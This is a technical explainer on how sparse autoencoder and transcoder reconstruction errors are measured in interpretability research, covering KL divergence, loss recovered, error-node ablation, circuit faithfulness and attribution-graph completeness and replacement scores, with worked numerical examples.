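Some researchers doubt that a dictionary should preserve the model's whole output distribution. If splicing in the reconstruction makes the correct token much less likely, the reconstruction error probably contained something worth explaining. If it only shifts a little probability among several wrong tokens, the error may have contained noise that an explanation can ignore. On this view, KL divergence penalises a dictionary for omitting details that don't need explaining.

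KL already discounts some of these changes, because it weights each token by its original probability. A token whose probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 adds only about 0.002 nats. Some changes among wrong tokens do matter, though. If a model is confidently wrong and splicing makes it wrong in a different way, the loss may hardly have changed, but someone studying the mistake has lost the behaviour they wanted to explain.

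It is easier to decide which changes matter for a circuit claim, because the claim is about a particular behaviour. In the subject–verb agreement task of Marks and colleagues, a change in the relative probability of "is" and "are" matters, but a change between "the" and "a" does not. A researcher can splice in the reconstruction on the task's own prompts and measure the relevant change directly, whereas an average over ordinary text could easily miss it. If agreement determined 2% of tokens and a dictionary lost it completely, raising the loss on each of those tokens by 1 nat, the average loss would rise by only 0.02 nats.

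KL also lacks a natural scale. A large model might lose most of its internal structure and still predict common tokens well, so the same KL divergence may mean much more damage in GPT-4 than in GPT-2. One way to judge a KL value is to compare it with the KL that some other error of the same size produces.

### Are SAE residuals worse than random errors?

*SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) compares SAE reconstruction error with random error of the same size in GPT-2 small, using public residual stream SAEs and 2 million tokens in sequences of 128. At one layer at a time, Gurnee replaced every activation x with its reconstruction and measured the KL divergence from the intact network's output. He then repeated the measurement with x replaced by a point the same distance away in a random direction.

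At every layer, the reconstructions produced a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times that of the random points and raised the loss 2 to 4 times as much. The whole distribution of KL values was higher, so a few extreme tokens did not explain the higher average. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, which make up a small part of the residual stream, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

He considered several explanations:

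- SAEs trained with a penalty on the size of feature activations tend to make those activations too small, which shortens the reconstruction. Gurnee compared the SAE with several kinds of perturbation and concluded that this shrinkage was not the cause.
- SAE errors at neighbouring tokens may be correlated and build up, whereas the random errors are independent. But when he replaced the activation at only one position, the KL divergence at that token was still more than twice as high as for a random point.
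- Rare tokens might be harder to reconstruct. He found no correlation between a token's frequency and the gap. The gap did correlate strongly between layers, so SAEs at different layers seem to have trouble with the same tokens.

The gap varied widely between tokens. Gurnee took single tokens at layer 6 and compared each reconstruction with 500 random points. Many reconstructions changed the model's output about as much as a typical random point did, and many others changed it far more. The average ratio alone therefore can't show which of these applies to a particular prompt.

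Several people replying to Gurnee's post questioned the random baseline, because a random direction lies mostly along directions in which real activations hardly vary. Another reply suggested that the gap might be a good sign. If an SAE has learned the right directions but gets the feature activations slightly wrong, its errors lie along directions the model uses and should do more damage than random ones. A partial replication on the first two layers of GPT-2 and Pythia-70M gave mixed results. At GPT-2's first attention layer, random perturbations had a very large effect.

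*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* later tested the first objection. Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's gap using random directions, then built more realistic perturbations from the difference between two activations from other text, or between two random vectors with the same average and covariance as real activations. An earlier experiment had perturbed towards another activation, but they avoided this because it also subtracts part of the original activation, which in itself makes the effect larger.

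With these baselines, the average KL was generally much closer to that of the SAE reconstructions. At layer 6 the two nearly matched for SAEs with different numbers of active features, but the match varied considerably between layers, for unknown reasons. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports the same conclusion with a different experiment, which moved one activation step by step towards a target and recorded where the output changed fastest. On average, this was at about step 41 when the target was a real activation or its SAE reconstruction, and at about step 52 when the target was random. The model therefore responds to SAE reconstructions much as it does to real activations.

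The residuals are probably not pathological in Gurnee's sense, at least in GPT-2, the model both follow-up studies used. But an estimate of the damage based on FVU and the assumption of random errors would still have been too low by a factor of two or more. A residual that changes the output about as much as a realistic perturbation is also not necessarily harmless, because that perturbation, the difference between two unrelated activations, contains features the model uses.

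### When splicing improves the loss

Loss recovered can exceed 100% if splicing in the reconstruction lowers the model's loss. Zeng and colleagues train a single SAE, ScopeSAE, on activations from several layers. For each token, they multiply the residual stream activation at each layer by the gradient of the predicted log probability with respect to that activation, and choose the layer with the highest result. They then replace the activation at that layer with its reconstruction. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 64 active features, this lowered the loss by 0.20 nats, giving a loss recovered of 103%. An ordinary TopK SAE at one layer raised the loss by 0.10 nats.

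On other measures, ScopeSAE did worse than the TopK SAE. Its normalised squared error was 0.24, compared with 0.13, and its KL divergence was about 4.5 times as high. The spliced network was further from the original even though it was better at predicting the text. The published KL figures, 495 and 109, are far too large to be nats per token, so only their ratio is useful.

To find the cause, Zeng and colleagues split the residual into a part along the gradient of the next token's log probability and a part perpendicular to it, then added each part back to the reconstruction separately. Adding the part along the gradient lowered the loss by another 0.11 nats, so the SAE had lost some useful information. Adding the perpendicular part raised the loss by 0.33 nats. The net increase of 0.22 nats is close to the 0.20 gap between the spliced network and the original, so the improvement comes from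 leaving out the perpendicular part.

A circuit method that estimates the residual's effect by multiplying the residual by the gradient would have put the effect of this perpendicular part at zero, because a small step perpendicular to the gradient should not change the predicted log probability. The effect of 0.33 nats must come from the size of the step, which is too large for a linear estimate to work, or from its influence on later tokens, which this gradient does not cover.

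Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment using the model's own most likely token instead of the actual next token, and the loss fell by nearly as much, 0.21 nats. Using the next token to help choose the layer therefore probably doesn't explain the fall. The loss fell by 0.44 nats on tokens where the original model's top guess was right, and rose by 0.14 where it was wrong. Splicing seems to have made the model more confident in guesses it was already making, which lowers the average loss if enough of them are right. If only about a quarter had been right, the two effects would have cancelled out, and loss recovered would have been 100% even though the predictions had changed substantially.

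The improvement appeared in all four models tested, and in Qwen2.5-0.5B it was 1.15 nats, which is a loss recovered of 133%. An improvement that large is surprising from a lossy reconstruction. All four models had been tuned to follow instructions, but the evaluation text was ordinary web text, so their original predictions may have been poorly calibrated for it. In the formula above, the real frequencies r would then be far from the model's probabilities p, so a distorted distribution could do better. Repeating the test on the corresponding base models would help check this explanation.

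Zeng and colleagues argue that the higher KL reflects sharper predictions rather than a corrupted reconstruction. That may be a reasonable defence if the aim is to find useful features. But a circuit claim is about how the original network produces its output, including its mistakes and uncertainty. A loss below the original's is therefore a deviation, just as a loss above it is, and a score of 103% should not count as better than 100%.

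### Dictionaries trained to preserve the output

A dictionary can be trained to preserve the model's output directly, as Dan Braun and colleagues did in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. During training, they splice the SAE's reconstruction into the network, measure the KL divergence between the original and new outputs, and adjust the SAE to reduce it, keeping the network's weights fixed. A penalty keeps the number of active features low, but nothing requires the reconstruction to resemble the activation.

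End-to-end training lets a dictionary reach the same loss with far fewer active features. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, an ordinary SAE needed 69 active features per token to keep the loss increase to about 0.14 nats, while an end-to-end SAE needed 28. But with the end-to-end SAE, the activations at every later layer were much further from their original values, which means the network was reaching a similar output through different intermediate states. End-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different features, so there seem to be many ways to get the output right.

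A reconstruction can leave the model's output unchanged and still mislead a circuit analysis. Suppose later layers calculate the logit for "are" by adding two coordinates of the activation. One is 1 when the subject is plural, and the other is 1 when a nearby noun is plural. For "The keys to the cabinets", the activation is (1, 1). A reconstruction of (0, 2) gives the same sum, so the KL divergence is zero. But in a circuit built from that reconstruction, the verb would appear to depend entirely on "cabinets". Training on squared error would penalise this mistake, but training on KL alone would not.

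A low KL is therefore weaker evidence about mechanism when the dictionary was trained to minimize it. For an SAE trained only to reconstruct activations, KL is a separate check, and a low value most likely means that the reconstruction kept what the later layers use. After training on KL, a low value shows only that the training worked. Testing on new text does not solve the problem, because a substitute route through the network can work just as well there.

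Braun and colleagues anticipated this objection and connect it with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They argue that optimising for performance makes sense because interpretability researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of the network's performance. This is a good reason to include KL in training, but it does not show that the dictionary preserves the computation that leads to the output. To address this, they train a second kind of end-to-end SAE that must also keep the activations at all later layers close to their original values. It needed 37 active features for a loss increase of about 0.12 nats. Its errors in later layers were about as small as an ordinary SAE's, and its features were similar across seeds.

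Lee and Heimersheim found another difference when they scaled the residuals of these SAEs to various lengths. For ordinary SAEs, the KL divergence grew much as it did for realistic perturbations. For both kinds of end-to-end SAE, it stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. The average distance between two real activations at that layer is about 82. This pattern would be expected if training had moved the errors to places where the output happens not to respond. Features from the purely end-to-end SAEs also had less effect on the output than ordinary SAE features, although their training was supposed to select for functional importance.

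Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, proposes a method that takes less compute than full end-to-end training. He trains an SAE on squared error as usual, then switches to an equal mix of squared error and KL for the last 25 million tokens. In his experiments on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, this reduced the loss increase by 20–50% and usually matched or beat full end-to-end training. When he trained on KL alone, the loss was virtually the same, but the SAE reconstructed the activations significantly less well.

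*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead reduces the loss by making small changes to the language model so that it works better with a fixed SAE. Karvonen compared this with his own method, extra training of the SAE, and with simple corrections placed after the SAE, and found that combining methods added very little. A rank-2 change to the SAE's weights, which is about the simplest kind possible, brought more than half of the benefit. Much of the damage from splicing therefore seems to come from one simple error that several methods can fix. If so, the loss increase can shrink a lot without the dictionary learning many of the features it was missing. Changing the language model also creates a problem for circuit work, because the lower loss is then measured on a different network from the one under study.

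Zeng and colleagues give an example of how little a dictionary may have to change to reduce KL. They froze ScopeSAE's encoder, so every feature kept the same activations on every input, and trained only the decoder, which sets the directions the features write, with KL added to the objective. KL fell from 495 to 98, and the improvement over the original loss disappeared.

Karvonen evaluated his fine-tuned SAEs on SAEBench, a set of tests that measure whether features are useful and correspond to recognisable concepts. SAEs with a standard ReLU encoder got better at changing one fact about an entity without affecting others, but worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. For TopK SAEs, both changes were smaller and in the opposite direction. SAEs trained end to end from the start had a similar loss but scored notably lower on several tests. He points out that this could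 be a flaw in the tests, because a model's real computations may be more tangled than the features that score well on them.

Karvonen expects lower KL to help circuit analysis by reducing the influence of error nodes, but he built no circuits to test this. A circuit's error nodes could be smaller because its features now carry information that was in the reconstruction residual, or because the features produce the same output in another way. To tell these apart, a researcher can compare later-layer activations with their original values on the circuit's own prompts, provided the dictionary was not also trained on those activations.

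## What happens when the residual is removed at many layers at once?

Researchers usually measure loss recovered and downstream KL with one dictionary in place at a time. But a circuit uses dictionaries at many layers, and a circuit made only of features leaves out the residual at all of them. Good scores at each layer don't guarantee a good score when all the dictionaries are in place at once.

Marks and colleagues published scores for each of their SAEs for Pythia-70M. Spliced in alone, each of the six residual stream SAEs recovers 92–97% of the loss and increases the loss by 0.24 to 0.58 nats. These increases add up to 2.85 nats. If splicing in all six together increased the loss by that much, the typical probability of the right token would fall to about a seventeenth of its original value. The combined increase can be larger or smaller than the sum.

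### How errors at different layers combine

For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose a model has 17 MLPs, and replacing any one of them with its transcoder shifts a certain logit difference by 0.1. If the shifts have random signs, replacing all 17 typically shifts it by √17 × 0.1, or about 0.4, and the KL is 17 times the single-layer value. If all the shifts have the same sign, the total is 1.7 and the KL is 289 times the single-layer value. The shifts are unlikely to be fully independent, since Gurnee found that SAEs at different layers tend to reconstruct the same tokens poorly.

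Errors at early layers also change the inputs to later dictionaries. Each dictionary is trained on the original network's activations, so an altered input may be unlike anything in its training data, and its own error may grow. Suppose each layer multiplies the error it receives by 1.2 and adds an error of size 1. After 17 layers the total is about 106. If the factor is 0.8 instead, the total is only about 4.9. A modest change in this factor can therefore affect the total more than the size of the residual at any one layer.

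*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes three tests that help to separate these effects for MLP replacements:

- In the single-layer test, the researcher replaces one MLP and leaves the rest of the network alone.
- In the clean-input test, the researcher replaces every MLP, but each replacement receives the activations that the original network would have produced.
- In the error-propagating test, each replacement receives whatever the earlier replacements have led to.

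A replacement that reproduced each MLP's computation exactly would get similar results on all three. If the error-propagating result is much worse than the clean-input one, altered inputs are probably the main problem.

### Replacing every MLP in an 18-layer model

Ameisen and colleagues let reconstruction errors propagate through their 18-layer model by replacing all its MLP outputs with a cross-layer transcoder's reconstructions and adding no residuals back. Attention ran as usual. With their largest transcoder, which had an average reconstruction error of 11.5%, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts.

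The prompts were a random sample from an open dataset of text similar to pretraining data, limited to those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with a confidence below 80%. This removed easy tokens, on which the two models would probably have agreed more often. It also removed every case where the original model was wrong, and nobody knows how well the replacement model reproduces those. Because of these exclusions, the 50% figure does not estimate how often the models agree on ordinary text.

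Matching the top token is also a coarse test. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30, a tiny error can swap their order, whereas a token at 0.75 can lose half its probability and still rank first.

Dictionaries that look excellent when tested one layer at a time could still change the model's top token on half of prompts when all are used together. The model has 17 MLPs, because its first layer has none. If each replacement independently left the top token unchanged 96% of the time, all 17 would do so on 0.96¹⁷, or 50%, of prompts. The real errors aren't independent, so this calculation is only an illustration.

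The match rate rose with the number of features and was higher for cross-layer transcoders than for transcoders trained separately at each layer. The remaining gap is one reason Ameisen and colleagues study a local replacement model instead. This model adds the residuals back, so it always produces the original output on its prompt, and that agreement is no longer evidence that the features are sufficient.

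### When the dictionary that explains less variance does less damage

Much of the residual stream at any layer is information carried forward from earlier layers, and dictionaries trained separately at each layer have to relearn it. To avoid this duplication, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *RESAE*, chose a few layers of a model and fitted a linear map (plus a constant) that predicts the activation at each chosen layer from the activation at the previous chosen layer. They then trained an SAE only on the part that the map failed to predict, and called it a residualized SAE, or ReSAE. "Residual" here means the map's prediction error rather than the dictionary's reconstruction error.

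To reconstruct a full activation, a ReSAE applies the map to the reconstruction at the previous chosen layer and adds its own output. If A is the linear part of the map and e_prev is the reconstruction error at the previous chosen layer, the new error is

e = A·e_prev + (error of the new SAE)

Part of each layer's error therefore carries over to the next, which makes it harder to explain a lot of variance.

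Poduval and colleagues compared ReSAEs with ordinary SAEs of the same dictionary size, 65,536 features. On Pythia-1.4B they used four layers (0, 6, 12 and 18) and between 40 and 320 active features per dictionary. The ordinary SAEs explained more of the variance at every sparsity, with a range of 82–90% compared with 78–86% for the ReSAEs.

They then replaced the activations at all four layers and measured the loss in nats. They call this loss "recovered cross entropy", which is different from the ratio called loss recovered. In a teacher-forced test, where every SAE receives the original network's activation, ReSAEs gave the lower loss at every sparsity. With 320 active features, their loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the intact model. In a sequential test, where later SAEs receive activations altered by the earlier replacements, ReSAEs did better with 160 or 320 active features,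 but ordinary SAEs did better with very few. In that last case, ranking the dictionaries by explained variance gave the correct order.

The reversal was clearer on Gemma-2-9B, where Poduval and colleagues replaced four, five or seven layers using 160 active features. In the sequential test, ordinary SAEs raised the loss by 1.59–2.37 nats and ReSAEs by 0.74–1.09. In the teacher-forced test, ReSAEs raised it by only 0.03–0.06 nats. Dictionaries can therefore add very little loss when they receive clean inputs, but most of a nat or more when they receive the output of other dictionaries.

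The teacher-forced test is a weak test of how errors combine, though. Replacing the residual stream at one layer overwrites the effects of earlier replacements on it, so if every SAE receives clean inputs, the model's output depends only on the reconstruction at the last chosen layer. That is layer 26 in all three sets of Gemma layers.

Poduval and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the dictionaries use their features. An ordinary SAE can raise its explained variance by reconstructing whatever is large, including information that the model merely carries forward. A ReSAE gets that information from the map and can use its features for what is new at its layer, which they think matters more for the next layers' computation. In the sequential test, the ReSAE also subtracts the part of its input that the previous reconstruction predicts. This removes some of the change caused by earlier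 replacements, so its SAE receives input closer to its training data.

But a ReSAE can also use more active features. Its reconstruction at the fourth Pythia layer includes the output of all four dictionaries, or up to about 1,280 active features when each uses 320, compared with 320 for an ordinary SAE. Some of the lower loss may come from these extra features, and comparing the two at an equal total number of active features would help to settle this.

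The same experiments show that replacing several layers together can raise the loss by less than the sum of the increases from replacing each one alone. Poduval and colleagues define overinteraction as the joint increase minus that sum. If replacing any one of four layers raises the loss by 0.5 nats, and replacing all four raises it by 1.2, overinteraction is 1.2 − 2.0, or −0.8 nats. For ordinary SAEs on Pythia-1.4B it was strongly negative, especially with few active features, probably because several SAEs lose the same information and losing it again does no further damage. The sum of 2.85 nats for Pythia-70M may therefore overstate the joint damage. For ReSAEs with at least 80 active features, overinteraction was much closer to zero, so the joint damage is easier to predict from single-layer tests, though not necessarily small.

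FVU and KL divergence can also rank replacements differently when one of them isn't a learned dictionary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) replaces the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B with versions that keep only some of their own neurons. Without further training, these had a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1. With a trained linear map added to their output, their KL fell below that of transcoders, but their FVU stayed much higher than the transcoders'. Adding more terms to the reconstruction lowered the FVU but not the KL. The paper concludes that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

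### Removing the error nodes from a circuit

All these tests use ordinary text, but a circuit claim concerns one task. Marks and colleagues tested their circuits directly by removing the error nodes and checking how much of the task performance was left. They measured this with circuit faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the average score on the task, such as the difference in log probability between the right and wrong verb forms. M is the full model, and C is the circuit, with every node outside it set to that node's average value at the same token position over the task's prompts. The empty circuit, ∅, has every node set to its average, so its output reflects the kind of sentence used in the task but not the particular sentence. If the full model scores 4, the empty circuit 0 and the circuit 3, faithfulness is 0.75. If removing the circuit's error nodes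 lowers its score to 1, faithfulness falls to 0.25.

Marks and colleagues found that circuits with fewer than 100 nodes, including error nodes, accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject–verb agreement. They measured this from layer 2 onwards because features in the earliest layers often respond to specific words that might not appear in the test sentences. When they removed the residual-stream error nodes, performance fell sharply and stayed low even in large circuits. Removing the MLP and attention error nodes reduced performance less.

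This difference comes from where the errors are, as with splicing at a single site, rather than from how much variance they contain. The residual stream SAEs explained 85–96% of the variance, about the same as those for MLP outputs (85–99%) and attention outputs (83–92%). If the residual stream's error nodes are removed at every layer, any information that one SAE fails to reconstruct is lost to all later layers, unless the model can recompute it. If only the MLP and attention errors are removed, the residual stream can still carry information that none of its features represent.

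Marks and colleagues had already found that the residuals cannot sustain agreement once a few important features are removed. The new test shows that the features cannot fully sustain it without the residuals either. Together, the results are consistent with these features contributing to agreement, but not with their being sufficient for it.

### A closer look at subject–verb agreement

A team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, tried to find out what the error nodes were doing. They used Gemma Scope SAEs to study subject-verb agreement across a relative clause in Gemma-2-2B. A typical prompt was "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb should agree with "girls". The results cover one task in one model, and the team described them as preliminary and partial.

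The team first confirmed that removing residual stream errors does more harm than removing MLP and attention errors. They also found a problem with the faithfulness measurement. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.833, but its faithfulness on many individual prompts was far below 0 or far above 1. On most of these prompts, the full model scored the right verb only slightly above the wrong one. The full model's result on those prompts was close to the empty circuit's, so the denominator of the faithfulness formula was close to zero.

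To remove these cases, they kept only prompts on which the right verb's logit exceeded the wrong one's by more than 4. This left 16,433 of 50,538 prompts, and average faithfulness fell to 0.526. Few individual prompts scored near this average, because the circuit worked well on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest.

Averaging scores over prompts before dividing makes faithfulness much more stable. Suppose the empty circuit scores 0 on two prompts. On one, the full model scores 5 and the circuit 2.5, so faithfulness is 0.5. On the other, the full model scores 0.1 and the circuit 0.3, so faithfulness is 3. The average of the two ratios is 1.75, but dividing the total circuit score by the total model score gives 2.8/5.1, or 0.55. Marks and colleagues define m as an average over prompts, so they compute faithfulness the second way. The filter also restricts the result to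 prompts on which the model is confident.

On the filtered prompts, the team set the residual stream error nodes at the last token to their averages at every layer except the last two (24 and 25), and faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then kept the errors ablated but restored about 25 selected features at layers 18 and 19 to their values in the intact model. This raised faithfulness to roughly 0.75–0.9, depending on the variant of the experiment. Much of the errors' contribution therefore seems to reach the output through a small set of features at these two layers.

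Ablating a few adjacent error nodes in the early layers did little, but ablating those at layers 11 to 18 together lowered faithfulness to about 0.3. Ablating error nodes also did more damage than ablating sets of features over equally long ranges of layers, even where a linear estimate gave the features the larger total effect. Later parts of a network can sometimes compensate for an ablation, so the mild effects in early layers don't prove that the errors there carry no information.

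The recovery fits several explanations:

- The model may build up a feature such as "plural subject" over several layers. The SAEs at layers 11 to 17 would then miss the unfinished versions, and the error nodes would carry them until the feature is complete at layer 18. This was the team's original hypothesis.
- The error nodes may contain ordinary features that the SAEs never learned. These could act partly through the restored features and partly by other routes, which would explain why recovery was incomplete. The team thought it odd that about a dozen SAEs in a row would all miss features for something as common as verb agreement.
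- The errors may carry older or redundant versions of the same mechanism. But ablating them had a very large effect for something that is only a backup.
- The errors may carry little information about agreement. Without them, the activations may be so unlike normal ones that later layers fail to compute the features they need.

The restoration experiment cannot show which of these four explanations is right. If restoring the features had done nothing, the team's hypothesis would have been wrong, but success is compatible with all four. Features at layers 18 and 19 that indicate the subject's number would help the model produce the right verb regardless of why they had failed to appear.

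### Lost information or an unnatural input?

A large drop after an ablation is ambiguous because the ablation both removes whatever information the residual carries and produces an activation that the network would not normally produce. An error node could be essential for keeping activations realistic without passing any information about the sentence to later layers.

Replacing the residual with its value on a paired prompt helps to separate the two explanations. If the residual from a sentence with a singular subject makes the model favour a singular verb in a plural sentence, it must carry information about the subject. The AI Safety Camp team found that such swaps raised the logit of the other verb form. Unnatural inputs are therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, although they may explain part of it. A further test could restore the linear and nonlinear parts of each residual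 separately, as Engels and colleagues did on ordinary text.

The value that replaces the residual also determines what the test removes:

| Ablation | New value of the residual | What it removes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Everything the residual carries |
| Mean | Its average over the task's prompts | Only what varies between prompts |
| Resample | Its value on another prompt | Only what varies between prompts, while adding information from the other prompt |

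Suppose the residual's component in the direction that favours plural verbs is 1.2 on plural prompts and 0.8 on singular ones. Mean ablation sets it to 1.0 on both, which removes the difference of 0.4. Zero ablation removes both that difference and the mean of 1.0. Mean ablation is better for testing whether the residual helps the model tell singular from plural. Zero ablation is the same as splicing in the reconstruction, so it is the right choice for testing whether the dictionary could do the task alone.

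In the AI Safety Camp experiments, zero ablation did more harm than mean ablation when the team ablated short runs of error nodes. But when they ablated nearly all the error nodes and restored features, zero ablation gave higher faithfulness than mean ablation, reaching 1.0 with 100 features restored. The team found this surprising. Zero ablation removes more and takes activations further from normal, but mean ablation does not guarantee a natural input either, because an average residual added to the features of one particular sentence is also an unusual combination.

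### How much does faithfulness depend on the method?

Faithfulness scores are sensitive to such choices even when no dictionary is involved. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested a well-known circuit of attention heads in GPT-2. The circuit completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary". The original study reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the difference between the two names' logits.

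Miller and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. The score rose substantially when they ablated connections between components instead of whole components, and the median was well over 100% in the version that best matched the original hypothesis. The score fell when they used resample ablation instead of mean ablation, or ablated at every token position instead of only those the circuit left out. It also depended on the order of the names in the sentence and on how many prompts went into the mean. Averaging the prompts' percentages gave a much higher score than computing one percentage from the averages, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

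Miller and colleagues argue that this is more than measurement noise, because the ablation partly defines the task. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection in it carries only token positions, which are the same on every prompt. Resample ablation therefore leaves the positions intact, and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys them, so the connection becomes part of the circuit. Three automatic circuit-finding methods had appeared to make mistakes on such models, but they recovered the correct circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined it with the same kind of ablation the methods used.

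The same applies to error nodes. A residual that carries the same information on every prompt, for instance that a verb comes next, belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. A faithfulness of 0.13 without error nodes therefore means little unless the paper also reports the replacement value, the token positions, which layers were spared and how the scores were averaged.

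High average faithfulness can also hide a failure on one kind of prompt. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests an automatically discovered circuit for the same name-completion task. The circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 98.7% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 9.3% of those the model got wrong. Including many more of the model's errors in the data used to find the circuit raised agreement on errors to 44.2% but lowered agreement on correct answers to 91.4%. Using mean or resample ablation also improved agreement on errors. A researcher who removes error nodes to test an explanation of a model's mistakes would need to check the prompts with mistakes separately, because a good overall score could come almost entirely from the prompts the model gets right.

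## How do graph completeness and replacement scores count the residual?

An attribution graph keeps the residual as error nodes, so a researcher can measure how much of the influence on the output starts there. Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores to do this. The graph completeness score is the share of nodes' direct inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes. The graph replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens. Both scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means that error nodes have no influence. The same graph can score high on one and low on the other.

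### Why the local replacement model always matches the original

Both scores describe the local replacement model, which Ameisen and colleagues build separately for each prompt. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, its normalisation denominators and the output of every MLP. They then replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder and hold the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values. At every layer and token position, they also add a constant equal to the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's reconstruction.

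These constants make the model match the original at every layer. Suppose the first MLP's output has a value of 10 in some direction and the transcoder predicts 7. The constant is 3, so the total is 10 and the second layer receives the same input as in the original model. The second layer's constant then corrects that layer's reconstruction, and so on up to the logits.

This would work equally well with a useless transcoder. If none of its features ever activated, the constant would be 10 instead of 3, and the output would still be identical. Matching the original output therefore isn't evidence that the residual is small or that the features matter. The 50% agreement that Ameisen and colleagues reported for their 18-layer model did test the transcoder, because they added no residuals back. In the local replacement model, a good transcoder can be distinguished from a useless one only by where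 the influence on the output comes from.

### From edge weights to influence

Edge weights can be positive or negative. To turn them into shares, Ameisen and colleagues divide each weight's absolute value by the sum of the absolute values for all edges entering the same node. If a feature receives +3 from one feature, −1 from another and +1 from an error node, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The matrix A holds these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source.

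A contains only direct effects. The strength of a longer path is the product of the shares along it, and the matrix A² adds up the strengths of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes. A³ does the same for three-step paths. The indirect influence matrix B adds up paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix, and the second equality is the matrix version of the geometric series formula. Edges only run forwards through the network, so the series stops at the length of the longest path.

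Take a small graph with one output logit, two features (F1 and F2), one input token and two error nodes. The logit takes 0.6 of its input from F2, 0.2 from F1 and 0.2 from an error node. F2 takes 0.5 from F1 and 0.5 from the other error node. F1 takes all its input from the token. The influence of each node on the logit is then:

| Node | One step (A) | Two steps (A²) | Three steps (A³) | Total (B) |
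| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| F1 | 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Input token | 0 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Error node feeding the logit | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Error node feeding F2 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

Only the token and the error nodes have no inputs, so all influence starts at one of them, and F1 and F2 only pass it on. The totals for the token and the error nodes therefore add up to 1.

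### Calculating the two scores

The replacement score is the part of that total that starts at input tokens. In the example it is 0.5, because the two error nodes supply the rest (0.2 and 0.3).

For completeness, the researcher takes the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, and averages these shares using each node's influence on the logit as its weight. The logit itself has a weight of 1. The shares are 0.8 for the logit, 0.5 for F2 and 1 for F1, so

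completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 1.6/2.1 = 0.76

This average covers only nodes that have inputs. Including the token and error nodes, each with a share of 1 because none of their input comes from an error node, would give 2.6/3.1, or 0.84. That would be an odd choice, because it would count error nodes as fully explained. A graph whose logit received all its input from a single error node would score 0.5 instead of 0.

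*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes the completeness score on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring these graphs, as a fraction of the incoming edges to all nodes. That description suggests a score of 0.76, since nodes without inputs have no incoming edges. But code that calculates one minus the error share for every node gives 0.84 unless it excludes nodes without inputs. When comparing scores from different programs, it helps to check how each one treats these nodes.

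The scores also depend on which output the graph explains. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for building attribution graphs, traces back by default from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those already make up 95% of the probability. Ameisen and colleagues weight each token's logit by its probability. For a claim about why a model prefers "is" to "are", a graph of the difference between the two logits is more relevant, and circuit-tracer can build one. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out in that graph, so the error nodes' share may be larger or smaller than in the default graph.

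### Why the two scores can be far apart

Ameisen and colleagues published example graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The cross-layer transcoder's graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph for per-layer transcoders, which were trained separately at each layer, had nearly the same completeness score (0.78) but a much lower replacement score (0.37).

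Path length explains most of the difference in replacement scores. If a share c of every node's input comes from features or tokens, a backward trace of d steps avoids error nodes with a probability of about c^d. On a different prompt, about capital cities ("Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:"), Ameisen and colleagues found an average path length of 2.3 steps for the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for per-layer ones. Using the completeness scores as c gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the published replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. This approximation is not part of *Circuit Tracing*, and some of the close match may be luck because the path lengths come from a different prompt.

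An exact relation avoids mixing prompts. Imagine tracing back from the logit by picking one incoming edge at each node, with a probability equal to its share, until the trace reaches a token or an error node. The replacement score is the probability that it ends at a token. A trace stops at the first error node, so it contains at most one, and the average number of error nodes per trace is one minus the replacement score. Completeness is the share of all steps that do not lead to an error node. If the average trace has D steps, then

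completeness = 1 − (1 − replacement) / D

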